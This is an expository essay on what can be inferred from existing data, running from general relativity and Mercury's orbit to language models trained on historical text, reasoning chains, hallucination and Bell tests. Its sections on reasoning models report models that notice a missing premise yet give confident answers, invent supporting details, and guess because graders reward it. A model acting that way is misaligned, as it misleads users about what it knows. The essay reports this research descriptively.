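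Thinking of a hypothesis is also different from confirming it. If nobody has thought of a hypothesis, the data may favour it by 50 bits without anyone noticing. A program that printed every possible theory would eventually print the true one, but its output wouldn't show which one that was. The hard part is picking a promising candidate out of millions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that most of the evidence a scientist needs goes into this step. Singling out one theory among a million takes about 20 bits, and only a few more make it nearly certain.

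### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the pull of the other planets explained most of this movement but left about 38 arcseconds a century unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to about 43.

Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016, not exactly 2. That would turn Mercury's orbit by an extra π × 0.00000016 radians each time round, which comes to 43 arcseconds a century, so Mercury's orbit could not count against Hall's law. Other data could:

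| Explanation | What its author adjusted to fit Mercury | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | The planet's mass and orbit | Astronomers searched for it and never found it |
| Hall's law | The power of distance | It gave the wrong motion for the Moon |
| General relativity | Nothing | Starlight bends near the Sun by the predicted amount |

On November 18, 1915, Einstein announced that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the anomaly. The theory adds a turn of

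6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

radians to each orbit. Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds, and the planet completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula years earlier.

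An old observation can be strong evidence for a new theory if the theory's author could not have adjusted the theory to fit it. Suppose a rival theory could have fitted any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds equally well, and the measurements narrowed the true value to a range of 2 arcseconds. The rival would have had a 1 in 50 chance of matching the measurements, while general relativity was almost certain to match them. The match therefore provides about 5.6 bits of evidence for general relativity over the rival.

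*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts how Einstein's search for a new theory of gravity began in 1907 with the thought that acceleration mimics gravity. Einstein was troubled that Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Experiments had shown that all bodies fall at the same rate, to about one part in a billion. The only known error in Newton's predictions concerned Mercury's orbit, and this was not Einstein's main reason for looking for a new theory.

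Some of the delay that followed was purely computational. By 1913 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right mathematical description of curved space. He and Einstein rejected it because they wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They published different equations, which Einstein spent two years trying to justify before returning to the earlier approach. A better mathematician could have corrected the mistake in 1913 with no new data. Most of the observations behind general relativity date from before 1890, so a much better reasoner might have reached the theory decades earlier.

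General relativity also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 calculated from Newton's laws. Nobody had tested this prediction until British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. The team on the island of Príncipe measured 1.61 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.30, and the team at Sobral in Brazil measured 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12.

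If the errors followed a bell curve, the Príncipe result provided only about 2 bits of evidence, or odds of four to one in Einstein's favour. The same formula gives 27 bits for Sobral, but that figure holds only if nothing was wrong with the telescope. Another telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, and the astronomers discounted that result because the images were blurred. Einstein had reached his prediction of 1.75 arcseconds by reasoning, but testing it required photographs of the stars.

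### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. The story adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame of a bent blade of grass.

In a reply, the computational physicist who writes as titotal takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence would give the theory a decently high probability, not just write down its equations. Three frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate, but many simpler theories would explain the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to imagine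 a body off screen about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple.

A second apple would not help either. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for this distance is about ten times smaller because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

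Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ even less. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. The frames therefore provide practically no evidence for one theory over the other, however long anyone studies them.

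Readers raised several good objections to titotal's argument, which treated Newtonian gravity as the default and asked what evidence could overturn it. The best is that if the data favour neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, they give no reason to make Newton's the default. A mind as comfortable with curved spaces as people are with flat ones might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is easier to simulate. But a law can be short to state and very hard to compute, so ease of simulation is a poor test of simplicity.

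titotal's better answer is that general relativity looks natural only to someone who already knows special relativity, which came from experiments with light and electricity. The reader who had raised the objection agreed, and did not try to defend the claim about three frames. One of titotal's own alternatives illustrates the point. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were aboard an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's thought in 1907 was that the two situations are equivalent, but it led to general relativity only because Einstein already had special relativity to build on.

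Other readers argued that the images hold much more than the apple's motion. A picture can contain megabytes of data, while the known laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte. Shadows and water drops show how light behaves. The existence of apples, and of somebody to film them, may rule out most possible laws, since a purely Newtonian world might not allow chemistry or life. But titotal had deliberately illustrated the essay with computer graphics of the apple and the grass, made by programs that used neither theory of gravity. One reader replied that even a rendered apple is evidence that the world contains someone who wanted to draw one.

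These arguments raise the estimate of how much information the pictures contain, but a megabyte of data may contain no evidence on a particular question. Ordinary cameras record only three broad bands of colour, so they cannot show the fine spectral lines from which physicists learned about atoms. A superintelligence would also have to explain how its theory leads to these particular pixels through a planet, an apple and a camera. That explanation would be far longer than the laws themselves, and the shortest combination of laws and explanation might include the wrong laws.

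Yudkowsky's literal claim may still be true, because a theory can be on a list of hypotheses with very little evidence for it. But a list of every possible description a kilobyte long would have about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. Unless its prior beliefs favoured something like general relativity, a superintelligence with three frames would have no reason to act on that entry rather than another. Einstein also needed a great deal of data, most of it from experiments designed to isolate one effect at a time.

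### Training models on the past

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more practical test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. The test is easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein was four years from completing the theory and had already published special relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light.

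In May 2026 five researchers published fuller rules for the Einstein Test. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough and gathers everything known before it. The testers describe to the model the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The model passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. The model may also ask for experiments, and a team supplies the results of any that were feasible at the time. A model could therefore pass by choosing good experiments, so a pass would not necessarily prove that the original data were enough.

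Developers have to train such models from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which leads to the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough?") that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated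 the language of old physics without explaining anything.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They quote Hassabis's question, but Talkie cannot be used to answer it because its training data end 15 years after Einstein's paper. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936.

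Their tests so far are more modest. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. Given the code for a cipher that shifts each letter by five places, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance on such problems is improving slowly as the models get larger.

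Later knowledge also leaks into the training text, because some old books have modern introductions and some documents are misdated. Talkie, for example, learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, checking both how surprising each event is to a model and whether the model can recall it. Surprise alone can mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured it in Chinese chronicles and found that it rose for later years even in models whose training text did not stop at 1840.

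These results are weak evidence about what a far more intelligent AI could infer. The historical models are small by current standards, and their training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human-transcribed text. The models' failures also cannot show that the old data were insufficient, because Einstein succeeded with them.

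Modern models are far more capable, but their training data includes the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the original names and 48 percent with every name disguised, where guessing would score 50. Relativity was the exception, at 100 percent throughout, because its formula is recognisable under any names. Memory cannot fully explain the overall drop, because accuracy also fell from 83 to 25 percent on the invented pairs, which the model had presumably never read about. Meaningful names therefore seem to help even when the model has no memory of the theories.

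An experiment with simulated planets avoids both problems. Zhang describes how Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many artificial solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but they found that it had inferred a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Since one simple law fitted all the data, the data were sufficient, but the model failed to use them.

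Zahavy thinks the problem is more basic. He argues that language models are good at generalising from many examples and increasingly good at proof, but "structurally incapable" of inventing the assumptions that a new theory starts from. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory, and might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by positing another planet. But he concedes that an AI could plausibly spot the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and could derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. A contradiction between two successful theories is also evidence of error, and a reasoner can find it without new measurements.

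*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI discoveries of the first two kinds but has only a question mark for the third. AI is progressing faster in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan told reporters that it had introduced small new abstractions, although it mostly combined ideas already in the literature.

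### What eye doctors had not seen

A computer has already found information that specialists missed during decades of looking at ordinary medical images. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients to predict their risk of heart disease. They also tested whether the network could identify a patient's sex, which eye doctors could only guess from such photographs. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which 97 percent of the time. Its estimates of patients' ages were off by about three and a quarter years on average.

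Edward Korot and colleagues repeated the result in 2021 with 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network identified sex correctly about 87 percent of the time for patients from the same study, which removes roughly 0.43 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about a patient's sex. Accuracy dropped to 79 percent on photographs from an eye hospital, and was lower still for patients with disease at the centre of the retina.

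At first nobody knew which features the networks were using. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the images influenced a network and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They tested these on one new set of photographs, then retested the ones that passed on another. Five passed both tests, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy in telling male from female eyes rose from chance level to clearly above it.

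No analysis can extract more about a patient than a photograph of the eye contains, but until 2018 nobody knew that these photographs contained enough information to predict the patient's sex. Doctors had presumably seen enough eyes to learn the differences between men's and women's. They had no reason to look for them, since they already knew each patient's sex. The discovery required many thousands of labelled examples, but hospitals had already collected the photographs for other purposes.

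### The floor under a language model's loss

For most data nobody knows how much is left to find, but there is a well-known estimate for text. A language model's loss is its average surprise at the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. In bits, it is

*L* = 2.44 + 586/*N*^0.34 + 593/*D*^0.28,

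where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models grow and the third as they read more, so they roughly correspond to approximation and estimation error. The 2.44 is the floor, which the researchers interpreted as the entropy of natural text.

They used their results to build Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and trained it on more than four times as much text. The two cost about the same to train:

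| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.44 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.44 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.79 |

(The terms are rounded.) Chinchilla lost a little by being smaller and gained more from the extra text.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data points from one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again, which gave a floor of 2.62 bits. They estimated that Chinchilla's data term was only 0.11 bits and that larger models and more text could remove 0.23 bits of its loss, down from the original estimate of 0.36. They also pointed out that the original margins of error were far too narrow, since margins that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff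 and colleagues had fitted a similar formula to a different collection of web text and put the floor at about 2.7 bits.

The estimates differ because no model has reached the floor. Researchers fit a curve to the losses they have measured and calculate where it would level off if models and training data grew without limit. Slightly different curves can fit those losses almost equally well but level off at different heights, so this is another case of underdetermination.

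Even a perfect estimate would apply only to models of the same general kind, trained in the same way on the same sort of text. When a web page gives the number 8,633 and then its two prime factors, a model that does not do the division will assign the factors a low probability. If no model in the experiment could do such calculations, the fitted floor would include the resulting loss, and the estimated entropy of language would therefore include computational uncertainty.

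## What longer reasoning does for language models

A language model that has to name the prime factors of 8,633 immediately will probably get them wrong, but it can find them if it writes out some divisions first. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of intermediate steps like this, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before answering. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, and each step in a chain becomes input for the next, so a longer chain allows more calculation.

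Reasoning models are a good test of what thinking can do without new information. What the model learned in training is fixed, and so is the question. If the model cannot search the web and researchers vary only the length of its reasoning, any change in its answers comes from the extra computation.

### Problems whose answer follows from the question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The question is hard for language models because they receive the word as a few multi-letter pieces, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, solved it by spelling the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

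Longer chains also help with harder mathematics. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters to reason, and called the result s1. Whenever it was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on a 30-problem competition exam from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two problems. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a later version, s1.1, at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose with the limit.

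More steps also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of containing no such errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) cites evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as chains get longer, partly because errors accumulate. Some answers, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, follow from the question but would take far too long to calculate.

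In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty changes along a model's chain of reasoning. They gave five small models school mathematics problems and calculated the entropy of each next-token prediction. Entropy tended to fall as the chain progressed, and it fell more steeply in chains that ended in a correct answer.

They then trained simple classifiers to use the shape of this decline and similar measures to predict whether the answer would be right. The best classifier scored a successful chain higher than an unsuccessful one 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using only the first 300 tokens gave 80 percent. On a set of logic puzzles, however, the classifiers for some models did hardly better than chance.

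Grünefeld and colleagues follow the usual convention and label this entropy aleatoric. But the answer to a school mathematics problem follows from the problem, and the model generated every token of the chain itself, so the fall in entropy cannot come from new facts about the problem. Some of the fall may reflect the predictable wording at the end of a solution, but uncertainty about the answer itself is computational.

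### Facts that the model never learned

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Researchers call confident false statements like these hallucinations.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person determines it. For a model that has never seen the date, 365 days are about equally likely, which is 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning cannot help in such a case. Their argument applies the data-processing inequality, with the trained model in place of the data. If the model holds *I* bits of information about an answer with *m* equally likely values, then

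*P*(no correct answer) ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

With *I* = 0 and *m* = 365, the model must fail at least 88 percent of the time. This limit is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7 percent of the time. The formula does not include the length of the chain.

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess in such cases, starting with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. This suggests, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about 20 percent of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that imitates the text well will make such statements about as often as people do, but it has to invent the dates. It should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays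 wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

This argument does not apply to every kind of fact. In an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for such errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Hallucinations also do not have to persist after later training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid them entirely by using a list of known answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

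Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without web access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

Longer reasoning often made wrong answers more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. In 95 percent of the new errors, the model had declined to answer when its chain of reasoning was shorter. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by about 4 points, but 93 percent of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers. So longer reasoning mostly changed how often the models answered, and had little effect on how many facts they got right.

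One example from gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. Asked when a certain researcher had received an honour, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer when it reasoned only briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then supported the date with invented details, and eventually wrote that it was fairly sure, though the date was wrong.

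The same researchers gave GPT-5 mini questions that require hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With the tool, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy from 41 to 53 percent and cut wrong answers from 17 to 8 percent. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. A model that works for longer can also run more searches, so the gain with the tool did not come from thinking alone.

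### Facts that the model stored but cannot recall

A model may fail to recall a fact it stored during training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest without reasoning. They then asked about the fact in other ways. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to name the famous band that played its first concert there.

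The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not reliably recall 26 to 34 percent of them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11 or 12 percent. Among facts that the models could not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of those they had stored and only 5 to 20 percent of the others. The few successes with facts that seemed not to be stored could be educated guesses, or the first test may have missed some stored facts.

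Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps when a question has no steps to work through. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy rose from 21 percent without reasoning to 26 percent with this filler, close to the 28 percent it reached with its real reasoning. The extra computation evidently helped even though the words meant nothing, but filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

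The content of the reasoning also helps. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but reached the right name when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues found that giving the model a list of the related facts from its own reasoning, with the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit.

This method can also mislead the model, because the model may invent the related facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41 percent of chains with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26 percent of chains containing a false one. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question.

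These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the benefit of further reasoning quickly levels off but also note that some reasoning can be better than none. Once a model has recalled what it stored, it can't retrieve anything more by reasoning longer. Until then, its uncertainty about a stored fact resembles uncertainty about a digit of pi, since reasoning can reduce both without new information.

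### Questions with a missing premise

Suppose a problem states how many sprints James runs each week and asks how many metres he covers, but does not give the length of a sprint. A model cannot work out that length however long it reasons, but it should notice with very little reasoning that the length is missing, because whether a problem contains enough information can be determined from its text.

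Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. They compared the average length of each model's responses to the original and altered versions, and counted how often it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the number:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
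|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 246 | 219 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 56% |

All three reasoning models wrote more than twice as much when the problem had no answer. Two of them were also much less likely than the ordinary models to point out that there was no answer. The third, o1, did better than both, so long reasoning does not have to cause this failure.

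In 95.5 percent of its reasoning chains, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question might be unsolvable, on average at about the second step. It then reread the question, tried out assumptions and guessed what the user meant, and usually gave a definite answer anyway. When Fan and colleagues asked it only "What is the value of *a*?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. After training in reasoning, two models declined to answer such questions 24 percent less often, on average. In the experiment that interrupted s1.1's chain of reasoning, longer reasoning improved its answers to problems that included all the necessary information. When information was missing, s1.1 did not decline to answer more often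 as its reasoning grew longer, and on one set of problems it declined less often. Results for o1 were mixed.

The likely cause is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Nearly all of these problems have an answer, so the models get little practice in saying that a problem has none. Other models can also pick up this behavior from a few examples. After Fan and colleagues trained a small non-reasoning model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable questions, it wrote longer responses and pointed out gaps in questions less often.

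A model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions, so a good test has to include answerable ones too. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. This separates models that decline too readily from models that pick an option even when none is right.

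Asking for the missing fact is even more useful. If a user asks about the weather in Portland, for example, a chatbot can ask which Portland they mean. In 2025 Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested this skill with QuestBench, a set of problems that each lack one piece of information. The model is given a list of questions and has to pick the one that would supply the missing information. Leading models did well on school mathematics, but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. Often they could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

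### Whether a model can tell which case it is in

To respond well, a model would need to distinguish a fact it lacks from a calculation it has not finished. Its token probabilities alone are a poor guide. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two sentences. A model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of 5 percent is probably making the fact up (Vänern is in Sweden). But the same probability for "lakes" in "Sweden has beautiful lakes" doesn't suggest an error, because "landscapes" and "cities" would also have been fine.

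They separated the two cases by comparing a small model with a larger one:

1. Find the tokens at which the small model is uncertain.
2. Check the larger model at the same points. If it is nearly certain, there was probably something to know, and the small model did not know it. If it is uncertain too, many continuations are probably acceptable.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the larger model's certainty from the small model's internal activity.

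The classifier could have relied on the small model's entropy, which tends to rise and fall with the larger model's. Comparing only tokens with similar entropy prevented this. The classifier was still almost perfect on Wikipedia articles, and did well on code and foreign-language text without further training. The small model's internal activity therefore contained information about what the model didn't know that was missing from its probabilities.

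They also tried a method that needs no larger model. It adds a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", to the prompt and then asks the model for the ending again. If the model is uncertain only because it lacks the one right answer, it should copy "Norway". It should be less likely to copy when many endings are acceptable. The method worked moderately well for one family of models and failed for another, which tended to copy whatever was in the prompt.

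If neither model has learned somebody's birthday, the comparison wrongly counts the uncertainty as a free choice of wording. It also cannot distinguish ignorance from unfinished computation, since the larger model may be certain because it calculates better rather than because it has learned more. Ahdritz and colleagues warned that their classifiers still missed too many cases in realistic text for practical use.

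Later researchers found similar signals for unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity indicates whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often leave this out. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such a signal without retraining the model. A separate program reads the model's internal activity and, when information seems to be missing, makes the model decline to answer or ask a clarifying question. In tests on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this worked nearly as well as telling the program which requests were incomplete.

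That is encouraging, but according to the same work, a question can be unanswerable for different reasons. The question or the accompanying document may leave out necessary information, or nobody may know the answer. A signal that detects one of these problems may not detect the others.

### Calibration and the reward for guessing

Models that have only learned to imitate text are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after further training by reinforcement learning.

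Longer reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) compares models with and without reasoning on factual questions in Korean, and measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its success rate. With reasoning, the error fell by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B but rose by 9 for the larger EXAONE 4.0 32B. Both ended up with errors of about 77 points. Qwen 3 8B was still far too confident despite improving, and it answered only 8 percent of the questions correctly.

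Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models for encouraging them to guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline.

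This would reward models for knowing how sure they are. Reasoning could help them judge that, but it would not supply the birthday if they didn't already know it.

### What has changed as models improved

Reasoning models can now count letters, and larger models have stored many more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia facts a model had not stored fell from 85 percent with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent with 27 billion. For the strongest models it was 5 percent or less. Many errors that once came from missing knowledge now come from poor recall, which more thinking can partly fix. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

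Longer reasoning still cannot supply facts that a model never learned. Zhao and colleagues' proof of this limit applies to any fixed model, whatever its size or ability. A more capable model will have learned more facts and may be better at indicating when it lacks one, but it will still have to look up the rest.

Language models still struggle to recognise when a question lacks a necessary premise, although no inherent limit prevents them from doing so. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families in September 2026. They warned the models that information might be missing, but every model still recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. The 83 people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, whereas the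 models tended to write more when a question was unanswerable.

The models usually needed no more than the first quarter of the chain to find the gap, so Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four of them with a reward that penalises reasoning beyond that point. On average, the models became 14.7 percent better at declining and their chains became 44 percent shorter, while they remained about as good at answering complete questions. The models in these tests had only 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't reliably indicate how often the largest current models make the same mistake. But they show that developers can use training to eliminate much of the mistake without giving the models new facts.

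## Physical limits from quantum events and chaos

Quantum events are the best candidate for randomness that no intelligence could remove. Under quantum theory, a radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying within its half-life, and there is no way to improve on those odds. The information needed for a better prediction may not exist, unlike a recorded birthday that a language model never learned but could look up.

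But a theory that gives only probabilities might be incomplete. The atom could have some hidden property that determines when it will decay, just as a covered coin is already heads or tails. Albert Einstein believed something like this.

### What Bell tests exclude

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a broad version of the idea. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, describe the simplest form of the test:

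1. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart.
2. Alice and Bob each choose freely between two measurements.
3. Each measurement gives either +1 or −1.
4. They repeat this with many pairs and then compare their results.

Suppose every pair leaves the source with hidden instructions that fix the result of each possible measurement. Call Alice's two results *a*₀ and *a*₁, and Bob's *b*₀ and *b*₁. Now consider the sum

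*a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ − *a*₁*b*₁ = *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁).

Bob's two results are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole sum is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average cannot exceed 2. The same limit applies if the instructions only shift the odds of each result.

For suitably prepared particles, which physicists call entangled, quantum theory predicts an average of 2√2, or about 2.83. The difference also shows in how often the results are equal for the first three combinations of measurements and opposite for the fourth. Pairs with hidden instructions can fit this pattern at most 75 percent of the time, while entangled pairs fit it about 85 percent of the time.

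Experimenters have observed averages above 2 for decades, and Del Santo and Gisin report that the best recent tests closed all the major loopholes. In those tests, Alice and Bob are too far apart for a signal, even at the speed of light, to carry one person's choice to the other before the measurements are over. The particles therefore cannot be carrying instructions of this kind.

The tests do not exclude every hidden cause. Bell's argument assumes that Alice's result does not depend on what Bob chooses to measure, and that their choices are not correlated with the particles' hidden properties. Theorists have shown that the argument still works when the second assumption is weakened a great deal, but anyone who drops it completely can still believe in hidden instructions.

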